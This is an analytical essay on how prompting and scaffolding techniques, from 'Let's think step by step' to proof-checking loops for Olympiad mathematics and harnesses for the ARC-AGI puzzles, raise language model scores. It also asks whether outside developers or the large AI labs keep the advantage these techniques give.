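The Tokyo study, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) by Kojima, Gu and colleagues, used no solved examples. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then sent the question and reasoning back to it with a request for the final answer. They mostly used text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, its accuracy rose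 from 17.7 to 78.7 percent.

They also tried other sentences on the same problems. Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 sentence scored 72.2 percent, close to the best wording, though the pair had not measured its effect themselves. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5 percent. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 percent and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5 percent, about the same as adding nothing. Extra words alone did not help, so the improvement evidently came from the request for reasoning.

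Some of the large differences in these results may partly reflect the form of the model's answers rather than better reasoning. In one test, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it. With the added sentence, its score rose from 12.8 to 91.4 percent. Guessing would get half of these questions right, so a score of 12.8 percent suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in a usable form. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer in different words, the score was 53.8 percent without reasoning and 87.8 percent with it, which is still a large gain but less than half the size of the first.

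The technique sometimes hurt performance on questions of everyday knowledge. The score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. When asked where a well-used toy car was likely to be, the model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, then chose "house" instead of the expected answer, "child's room". *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) similarly found that the technique helped mainly with mathematics and symbol manipulation, a much narrower benefit than a general increase in ability.

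### Who gained

Wei and colleagues found that their examples, which helped PaLM so much, improved results only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored lower than with a plain prompt. Kojima and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tried their sentence on models with 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters.

The earlier calculation, in which the weakest model gained most on the shortest job, assumed that a technique halves every model's error rate. That assumption fails here, because a small model that writes nonsense at each step has not reduced its error rate, even on a problem with only a few steps. Gwern's explanation is that small models do not understand what the prompt asks for and make too many errors to carry it out.

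Only a few organisations had trained models of the necessary size by 2022, so the technique widened the gap between their models and everyone else's. People running small models on home computers got no benefit. But OpenAI sold access to its large models, and a customer with no research budget could use the sentence as easily as a company could. Customers also no longer needed to fine-tune. Text-davinci-002 with the added sentence solved 40.7 percent of the GSM8K problems, while a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such problems, without the additional checking model, had solved 33 percent. What Pilz and colleagues call the access effect reached only people who could pay per answer to use a large model.

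None of the companies with large models gained a lasting lead. Kojima and colleagues tested the same sentence on OpenAI's model and Google's.

| Model | Test | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Google's PaLM | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Google's PaLM | MultiArith | 25.5% | 66.1% |

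On GSM8K the two models gained nearly the same amount, 30.3 and 30.5 percentage points. On MultiArith, PaLM was 7.8 points ahead without the sentence and 12.6 points behind with it. OpenAI's extra training in following instructions may explain why the instruction alone helped its model more there. As the optimist would predict, Google's researchers had helped to publish a technique that improved a competitor's product at least as much as their own.

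Google could hardly have kept the idea to itself, because players had posted it on a public forum before any company's researchers wrote about it. The case is therefore good evidence about discoveries that outsiders can make by typing prompts, but not about techniques that take a laboratory to find. Nobody had to pay for the idea or for any training, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that each answer took about ten times as much computing.

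### How far the tests had underestimated GPT-3

The software designer Andy Matuschak concludes in his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before its release. The GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before the one by Wei and colleagues. In his view, people therefore learned a year and a half late that a model already available to the public was much more capable than they had thought. Wei and colleagues had also written that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

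The ability was unknown for much less than the full 19 months, because AI Dungeon players had seen it within weeks. For most of that time the trick was known, but few of the people who measured models were using it. No test before the release could have included a trick that nobody had found, but OpenAI could have read the forums in August 2020, tested GPT-3 again, and restricted access if the new results had been alarming.

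The largest published gains don't directly measure what the 2020 model could do. The rise from 17.7 to 78.7 percent came from text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had trained on additional data up to June 2021. But Kojima and colleagues also ran the original GPT-3, and the scores of its largest version on MultiArith rose sharply too when they asked for steps, so the 2020 weights did contain some ability that ordinary prompts had not brought out.

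A second technique soon raised the scores further. In self-consistency, introduced by Wang and colleagues (2022), the model solves each problem many times, with the working written out, and the most common final answer is taken. This helps because correct solutions tend to agree on the answer, while wrong ones tend to go wrong in different ways. The same PaLM weights solved 12.5 percent of the GSM8K problems when the model answered directly, 43.0 percent with the step-by-step sentence alone, and 70.1 percent with the vote added. A tester who knew about step-by-step prompting but not the vote would still have underestimated PaLM by a wide margin.

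Lists of what models cannot do had the same problem. BIG-Bench is a large collection of language model tests, many of which include scores from human raters. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues selected tasks on which models had scored below the average rater and named the selection BIG-Bench Hard. When they asked models to write out their steps, the models outscored the average rater on some of these tasks, so some of the apparent limits had come from how earlier testers put the questions.

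All this supports the pessimist's claim about the order of events, since a technique appeared after the release and raised the scores of a model that people were already using. It doesn't support the further claim that such a rise is dangerous, because the new ability consisted mostly of solving school arithmetic and small logic puzzles. A jump from 12.5 to 70.1 percent would mean something quite different on a test of breaking into computer systems, and these experiments don't show whether to expect gains of that size there.

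### From prompt to training

Once a company knows its model answers better with written steps, the obvious next move is to train the model to write them without being asked. The simplest way is to have a model solve many problems step by step, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train it on those. According to *Inner Monologue*, training on such material had become standard by 2023 and produced large gains in capability.

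Companies later went further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The problems come from fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), calls this method the major new stage of training in 2025. He says models learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they have worked it out. Developers sell the results as reasoning models, which were still new when OpenAI released o1 in 2024.

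Models that companies do not sell as reasoning models also began to reason step by step. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* includes a 2025 study in which Maini tracks OpenAI's models from June 2023 to August 2025 and asks why the ordinary ones had started "thinking out loud". Once a model does this by default, a user who adds "Let's think step by step" is asking for what it would do anyway and cannot expect the large gains of 2022.

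Written steps remain important. Woodruff and colleagues (2026) estimated how long a problem the leading models can solve when they are not allowed to write out any reasoning. According to Gwern's entry for the paper, the models have a 50 percent chance of solving problems about three minutes long, where length normally means the time a person would need. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics with its reasoning written out, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports. The two results come from different kinds of test, so the gap between them can't be measured, but they suggest that today's models depend on written steps at least as much as PaLM did.

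Training models to reason step by step also changed who could pass the technique on. In 2020 a player could share the whole discovery in a forum post, and a reader could apply it to GPT-3 the same evening. A company that wants its own model to reason well without a special prompt has to pay for training, and may need methods that its competitors have not published, but users no longer need to know the trick. People also still discover simple prompting techniques. In 2025 Leviathan and colleagues reported that models that do not reason before answering do better when the user repeats the prompt.

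## One public scaffold, three companies' models: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Step-by-step prompting worked on both OpenAI's and Google's models, but mostly on school arithmetic. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2025 was a much harder test. Secondary school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, and graders award up to seven points for each written proof. Soon after the contest, Yang and Huang (2025), in *IMO 2025 Problem Solver*, released a scaffold that can run on models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code. A model from each company solved five of the six problems with this scaffold, though none of the three would have won even a bronze medal with a simpler method.

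### How the scaffold works

The scaffold calls the same model for every task, each time with a different prompt.

1. **Solve.** The model writes a first proof. The prompt asks for rigour and tells the model to admit it if the proof is incomplete.
2. **Improve.** The model gets its own draft back and reworks it.
3. **Verify.** In a separate call, the prompt tells the model to act as an Olympiad grader. The model goes through the proof step by step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks a proper reason.
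4. **Review.** The model goes through this bug report and removes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the proof in response to the report, and the scaffold returns to step 3.
6. **Accept.** The scaffold accepts a proof only after five clean checks in a row.

The second step matters because a single call often doesn't allow enough reasoning for an Olympiad problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's model, could use about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning in one call. When the tokens run out, the model has to write up whatever it has. The second call starts from that draft and gives the model another 32,000 tokens to work on the missing parts, and each correction adds more. Sampling many separate answers doesn't have this effect, because every attempt starts from nothing and stops at the same limit.

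### The same score with three models

As baselines, the pair used scores from MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new mathematics competitions. These baselines already used a simple scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the model wrote 32 solutions to a problem, judged them against each other in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. MathArena repeated this four times.

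| Model | Developer | Best of 32 solutions | With the public scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The pair's paper reports a result of about 85.7 percent with the scaffold, although five of six problems is 83.3 percent. The higher figure would be right for 36 of the 42 points, with five perfect proofs and one point on Problem 6. But MathArena's marking scheme gives the first point on that problem for a construction that achieves the right answer, and Gemini's answer was 4,048, which Epoch AI calls the naive guess. The correct figure therefore seems to be 83.3 percent.

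In the first runs with Gemini, the pair also told the model to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They argued that such general hints only save computing. The first hint may have done more than save computing. Epoch AI says a single insight solves Problem 1, and the reference solution it quotes uses induction at that point. No publicly available model had solved this problem in MathArena's test. When the pair later deleted the hints and changed nothing else, Gemini still solved both problems but needed more computing. Grok-4 and GPT-5 had no hints.

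Unlike the other two models, which were available before the contest, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the problems and their solutions had appeared online. This makes it harder to rule out that GPT-5 had seen them.

MathArena ran a cleaner test later in July. It used the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the International Mathematics Competition for University Students, a ten-problem contest held after the pair had released the code. The scaffold scored 94.5 percent, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. The comparison score was 57.7 percent, which would have placed 92nd. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck et al., 2026) explains that experts from MathArena's own team wrote the marking schemes and graded the proofs. The pair describe the 57.7 percent as the score of the base model alone, but MathArena's systems included a best-of-32 version of Gemini, so it may again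 be the score for the best of 32 solutions.

This result is better evidence than the Olympiad score that the scaffold works, because the scaffold's inventors chose neither the problems nor the graders. But it covers only one company's model. The evidence that the scaffold works equally well on all three companies' models still comes from the inventors' own runs. They published the proofs in full, so anyone can check them. But in August 2025 Epoch AI noted that nobody had registered the Gemini test in advance or independently verified the result.

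### Computing costs and wrong proofs

The scaffold probably used far more computing than the baselines. The baselines chose the best of 32 solutions, which takes 32 calls to write the solutions and 31 to compare them in pairs. At 32,000 tokens a call and $10 per million tokens, that costs at most about $20 a problem. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of the public scaffold on a harder set of problems, where testers reran it up to 100 times per problem until it returned an accepted proof. It puts the maximum at $1,920 a problem and the typical cost at about $372, roughly 18 times the baselines' $20 maximum. The original Olympiad runs may have cost less.

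Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the additional computing alone. Dang and colleagues tested this on their own scaffold, also with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a proof gets stuck, their scaffold extracts the unproved claims the proof depends on. The model then tries to prove or refute each claim in a fresh call, without seeing the rest of the proof. The full scaffold scored 55 percent, compared with 34.3 percent without this step, even though the researchers allowed every problem in the reduced version as many tokens as the full scaffold had used on its hardest one. So the way a scaffold organises its calls can matter a great deal even when the amount of computing is the same, but nobody appears to have run the same test on Yang and Huang's scaffold.

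Their rule of five clean checks is also less strict than it looks. The harder problems came from IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 compiled by Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public scaffold accepted a proof for 28 of them. Most of these proofs were completely wrong, and human experts gave the scaffold only 24 percent overall. Google DeepMind had a competing system in the same test, but independent evidence supports its criticism of the rule.

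Dang and colleagues found one cause when they ran the scaffold themselves. In one case, the model wrote that its solution was incomplete and then listed two partial results as proved. The verifier evidently checked only whether those partial results were true. It accepted the solution in six of 20 repeated checks, but never after the researchers deleted the admission and left the rest unchanged.

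Repeated runs make such mistakes more likely to be accepted. If a faulty proof passes 30 percent of independent checks, it has only a 0.24 percent chance of passing five in a row. But if each of 100 runs produces one such proof, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 22 percent. A user who can't judge the mathematics couldn't tell an accepted faulty proof from a correct one.

### What one hard problem concealed

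The identical scores in the table are little help in comparing the three models, because the 2025 Olympiad had no problem of the right difficulty to separate a somewhat better model from its competitors. Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where the hardest get about 50. He rated the first five problems of 2025 between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, and Epoch AI counts only two other problems since 2000 as difficult as the sixth.

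Very different systems solved the same five problems and no others. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's unreleased models did so, as did a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs a computer can check. ByteDance's Seed Prover, which writes the same kind of proof, first reached a silver-medal score, then completed the first five problems after a longer search.

It is easier to see who gains on harder problems, because they separate the models better. Dang and colleagues ran their scaffold on IMO-ProofBench Advanced with two more companies' models and graded the results automatically. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 23.8 percent with a single call to 85.7 percent with the scaffold, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, rose from 15.2 to 66.7 percent. Both gained a lot, as the optimist would expect of a technique that works on rivals' models, but the stronger model gained more,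 and the gap between them grew from 8.6 to 19 percentage points.

### How long the companies' lead lasted

OpenAI announced its result on the weekend of 19 July 2025, right after the closing ceremony, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Its experimental model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access, and OpenAI said it had not built the model specifically for the Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2025) announced its result on Monday 21 July, for an advanced version of Gemini that also kept to the time limit. Official IMO graders assessed Gemini's proofs, whereas OpenAI's gold-level score was the company's own claim.

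Both companies said little about their methods. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* describes Google's method as "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. Google DeepMind had also trained its model on more data about proofs and problem-solving. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said it gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on how to approach the Olympiad.

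Yang and Huang's code was public before the end of July. Measured by the number of 2025 problems solved, the companies' lead over anyone with access to Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore lasted less than two weeks, or a little longer if solutions with hints don't count. Yang and Huang reached the same score with a different approach and a model Google was already selling, though neither company had published its method. This supports the optimist's claim that others soon work out what a discoverer keeps secret. It also supports the pessimist, because MathArena had tested the same model with a reasonable technique and found it far below medal level.

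The companies' systems were still better in ways the score did not show. Epoch AI considers their reliability the real achievement, because each produced five proofs without a logical gap in a single submission, whereas users of the public scaffold could keep running it until it accepted a proof. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, the version of Gemini that had won gold scored 65 percent, against 24 percent for the public scaffold.

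On these harder problems the lead lasted months. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a specially trained model with a scaffold that generates and checks proofs on a very large scale. It scored 61.9 percent, at an estimated cost of up to $3,000 a question. Dang and colleagues later passed Google DeepMind's 2025 system, scoring 87.6 percent for about $9 a question, although they used the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and an automatic grader produced the score. By then Google DeepMind had another unreleased system, Aletheia, which scored higher than Dang and colleagues' scaffold when human experts did the grading.

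### Open recipes and official graders

The organisers of the Putnam competition, a contest for North American university students, agreed to mark AI systems' solutions in December 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues submitted proofs from another open-weight DeepSeek model, which they ran with the scaffold published for DeepSeekMath-V2. The official jury knew that an AI had written the proofs and gave them 86 percent, enough for a place among the top three human participants.

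At the 2026 Olympiad, the chip company NVIDIA went further and released almost everything its system needed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's open-weight model. Official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than the minimum for a gold medal. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

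The system follows the same cycle of writing, checking and correcting as the 2025 scaffold, but NVIDIA also trained two specialised versions of Nemotron for it, one of them on proofs and corrections generated with a DeepSeek model. In the first round, the original model and the two specialised versions together write 384 attempts at each problem. Each specialised version then judges every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements are favourable. If none passes, the system revises the best attempts and checks them again, for up to eight rounds.

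Moshkov and colleagues measured the effect of this strictness on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were correct. The unanimous rule accepted 1.1 percent of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3 percent of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 favourable judgements raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17 percent. They preferred the strict rule because a rejected correct proof remains available for later rounds, whereas accepting an incorrect one ends the search.

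Even so, the models overestimated their result. During the contest, the system's own verifier estimated the score at about 32 points, and the jury of outside models later gave nearly the same estimate. The two-point overestimate came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded one point for each proof. A competitor's model can therefore make the same mistake when it checks a proof.

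NVIDIA published the two specialised versions, the training data, the code and the submitted proofs. Anyone may download them, but few could repeat the contest run. It used about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to running more than 500 of NVIDIA's advanced chips throughout both sessions. The run had produced all six submitted proofs after about 1,460 of those hours, but nobody could have known then that the rest of the search would not improve on them before the deadline.

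Cheap access came from better models instead. The best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5 percent on its problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the 2026 edition. Dekoninck and colleagues graded its answers with a jury of models and then reviewed them by hand. They estimate the model's average cost across their tests at $1.26 a problem. By then, an OpenAI customer could get proofs at this level without setting up a scaffold like the one from 2025. The best open-weight model in the same test, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, scored 60.7 percent.

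## Public and private scaffolds on the ARC puzzles, 2024 to 2026

The ARC tests cover a longer period than the Olympiad comparison, which covers six problems and a few months. One organisation has tested both laboratories' models and outsiders' scaffolds since 2024, usually on hidden tasks, and has published what the results cost. Individuals and small companies beat the laboratories several times by using the laboratories' own models. In September 2026, however, one of the largest gains came from features that OpenAI had built into its service.

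### What the tests measure, and why outsiders could enter

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a system works out a new rule from a few examples. Each task shows several pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a task in which a person might see spaceships with coloured particles on the exhaust side. The rule moves each ship's particles to its nose, which lengthens the ship in its direction of travel.

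The nonprofit ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded in 2024, now runs the tests. It calls the original version ARC-AGI-1 and added a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), recent progress in AI had made a finer measure necessary. A solver gets two guesses at each new grid, and for every ARC-AGI-2 task, at least two people in a group of about 400 found the answer.

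ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public set, so developers can tune a scaffold on it. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for its leaderboard and sends those tasks only to companies that agree not to keep them. It reserves the fully private set for a separate contest with tight limits on computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that contest in 2025 and that the best scored 24 percent.

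Outsiders could compete on the leaderboard because entrants could call commercial models over the internet and didn't need their own model or data centre. ARC Prize now allows up to $10,000 in running costs for such an entry, runs the code itself on the semi-private tasks, and repays up to $2,500 for a new high score. It verifies only open-source submissions, so the record leaves out any outsider who kept a better scaffold secret. The record therefore can't show how often people who find better scaffolds publish them. It is more useful for seeing how much a published scaffold adds to a model's score and how long its advantage lasts.

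### Program search and refinement

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI-1 task and used the task's example pairs to check which programs worked. ARC Prize gives his score as 43 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* lists GPT-4o by itself at 5 percent. The two scores may come from different task sets, but that alone can't explain such a wide gap.

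Jeremy Berman soon applied the idea to a rival company's model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, and took first place on the same leaderboard. He writes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that Greenblatt's post made him wonder whether he could push existing models further.

Poetiq, a start-up founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, announced a result on ARC-AGI-2 on 20 November 2025. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), ARC Prize later verified a score of 54 percent on the semi-private set, at $30.57 a task. The previous best was 45 percent at $77.16 a task, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at much greater length than Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq had used Gemini 3 Pro, so an outside company scored higher with a Google model than Google's own system did.

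Poetiq's scaffold is what ARC Prize (2025) calls a refinement loop. Typically, the model proposes a solution, often as a program, and software tests it on the example pairs. The model then uses the errors to revise the solution, and the process repeats until the solution fits all the examples. The Olympiad scaffold also alternated between checking and correcting, but there the model had to judge its own proofs. On ARC, software can verify with certainty that a program fits the examples, although the program may still fail on the new grid.

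Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored 31 percent for $0.81 a task, so the loop added 23 percentage points and multiplied the cost by about 38. Poetiq reported that the same loop brought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar accuracy, for about $60 a task. If the company's result is right, the loop nearly eliminated Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro, which had been 37.6 percent to 31 percent without it.

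Puck, a news site, reports that Poetiq got its result in six months with six people and spent $40,000 on hardware. Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the cost of elicitation techniques would leave out those three person-years of skilled work. Even with that work included, the project took very little compared with training a leading model.

Poetiq's verified score did not stand out for long. By mid-December OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9 percent without a scaffold for $1.90 a task. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 percent. Poetiq then ran its own system on GPT-5.2. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), it reached 75 percent for under $8 a task after the company adjusted the prompt and code. This score comes from the public set, so it isn't directly comparable with the verified 54 percent.

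### Inside Land's scaffold

Johan Land, an independent researcher, developed his scaffold over several months in the autumn of 2025. AI models helped him design and write it.

1. The scaffold gives the task to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts get the grids as text and some as a picture, while others have to produce a program that transforms the grids.
2. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the scaffold makes no more. Otherwise it continues to 29.
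3. GPT-5.2 receives all the attempts, with their explanations, in a single long prompt. It chooses the two answers it considers most likely and may combine parts of several attempts into a new one. Three copies of this judge work independently.
4. Each judge's first choice gets two points and its second choice one. The two answers with the most points become the scaffold's two guesses.

Land used judges because he expected the majority to be wrong on the hardest tasks. In one case, twelve attempts agreed on a wrong answer, eight agreed on another wrong answer, and only one was right. The judges found that the examples did not show what happens at the edge of the grid, and used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. Self-consistency, the majority vote that had helped so much with school arithmetic, would have missed the correct answer.

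Such rescues were uncommon, however. The scaffold solved 128 of the 167 test grids in the public set. Land calculates that the judges' choices gained seven grids over a majority vote and combining attempts gained one more, so a majority vote among the same attempts would have solved about 120. Most of the improvement over a single model therefore seems to come from making many varied attempts. The judges also missed 17 grids for which at least one attempt was correct.

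The scaffold scored 72.9 percent on the semi-private set at $38.99 a task, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. The table compares this result with the verified scores of the separate models.

| System | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Cost per task | Share of the 29 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.40 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 | 21, and all the judging |
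| Land's scaffold with all three | 72.9% | $38.99 | 29 |

The scaffold beat the best of its three models by 20 points, at about 20 times the price. Land compares his result with a score of 54.0 percent that he attributes to Gemini 3 Pro as a standalone model, but that score belongs to Poetiq's scaffold. Nobody has measured how much each model contributed, because a full run costs about $2,400 and Land didn't repeat it with one model removed. The headline scores come from single runs.

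Land's own test on the public set gave a score of 76.1 percent at $19.69 a task. He attributes most of the difference in cost to failed calls to OpenAI's service. Even in the cheaper run, 84 percent of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed. The lower score is probably due to ARC Prize's use of a mode in which OpenAI retains no data, which keeps the tasks secret but disables tool calls. GPT-5.2 could still write programs in this mode but could not run them and correct its mistakes, so one of Land's methods depended on a feature that OpenAI controlled.

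Land published the full code and, for the public run, more than seven million lines of prompts, answers and judges' explanations. He also listed what had not worked. Detailed instructions about how to reason worsened results on the hardest tasks, and so did having a model build on earlier attempts, because the attempts became too similar. Poetiq, however, had succeeded with repeated refinement. Land didn't compare the two approaches using equal amounts of computing, but evidently more than one kind of scaffold could raise scores a great deal.

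### How the laboratories caught up

Land's record lasted only days before an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent, up from 45.1 percent for the preview version. But Land had submitted his scaffold on 15 December, seven weeks before ARC Prize announced its score, and Google may also have had its upgraded system running for some time before February. The announcement dates are therefore a poor measure of how far ahead either was.

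They are even weaker evidence of whether Google used Land's ideas, because laboratories had other ways to reach the same scores. ARC Prize noted that Greenblatt's results strongly resembled those of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, in that accuracy rose steadily in both as the computing per problem multiplied. But researchers had known since 2022 that longer reasoning and repeated attempts help, so OpenAI did not need Greenblatt's post to arrive at something similar.

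In December 2025 ARC Prize predicted that general refinement methods would move "behind the API", meaning that companies would build them into the services they sell, so customers would no longer have to. Later scores fit this prediction. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. In ARC Prize's standard ARC-AGI-2 test, the model receives a task and returns a grid, with no outside scaffold or tools.

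Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colours for those numbers. This strongly suggests that it had seen plenty of ARC material in training. If so, some of the laboratories' improvement is specific to this kind of puzzle. Scaffolds such as Land's, which he tuned on the public tasks, have a similar weakness.

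Land expected any fixed scaffold's advantage over its best single model to shrink as models improved. Outsiders could respond by moving the scaffold to the newer model, as Poetiq did within weeks. Neither the outsiders nor the laboratories kept a lead for long, which is what the optimist would predict.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. A game can last for hundreds of moves, so the result depends heavily on what a model can remember from one move to the next.

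OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent in ARC Prize's official test. OpenAI investigated and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

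OpenAI turned on two settings in its API. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Opus 5 earned that score on the semi-private games with the official scaffold.

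Chollet responded that entrants may not use scaffolds built for the benchmark but may use general settings that are available to all of a company's API customers. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but said he would accept this as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize therefore tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's own company designed, which for Astra meant retaining the hidden reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, with the total cost of each run.

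| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two scores that news reports usually quote, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, OpenAI's features added 36 points with maximum reasoning and 45 with high reasoning, and they made every run cheaper. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with these features and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW had earlier compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent without mentioning that the scaffolds differed. On 28 October 2026, the news site EconoTimes still quoted 62.7 and 99.9 percent for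 Astra.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker intended it to have. ARC Prize will report both scores and does not claim that either shows Astra to be a general intelligence.

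### Features that only the provider controls

Anyone who builds a product on OpenAI's models can use the two settings. A competing laboratory can't use them with its own model, because the retained reasoning passes between requests in a form that only OpenAI can read. Land's judges could compare the work of three companies' models because each model had explained its answer in ordinary text, but an outsider can't combine hidden reasoning in that way.

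But competitors can build equivalent features, and may have done so first. According to The Decoder, the July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic already offered for Claude. The idea of letting a model keep its reasoning is public, but a rival has to do its own engineering to use it, whereas it could copy the prompt "Let's think step by step" in seconds.

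OpenAI's features added more points to Astra's score than Poetiq's loop or Land's scaffold had added to the models they used, but this is weak evidence that the largest gains are moving to the providers. The older tests fit into a single request, so memory between requests hardly mattered. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in its own products, while the Standard harness does not retain it. Much of the 36-point difference may therefore reflect the loss of that reasoning under the Standard harness rather than a new technique.

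It is also unclear how much of the gain only OpenAI could have produced, because OpenAI and ARC Prize published results only for the two settings combined. Any programmer can write software that summarises old moves, but only OpenAI can restore the hidden reasoning. If summaries account for most of the improvement, a public scaffold could provide much of it. Researchers could test this by running Astra with a well-designed public memory system and comparing the result with both of ARC Prize's harnesses.

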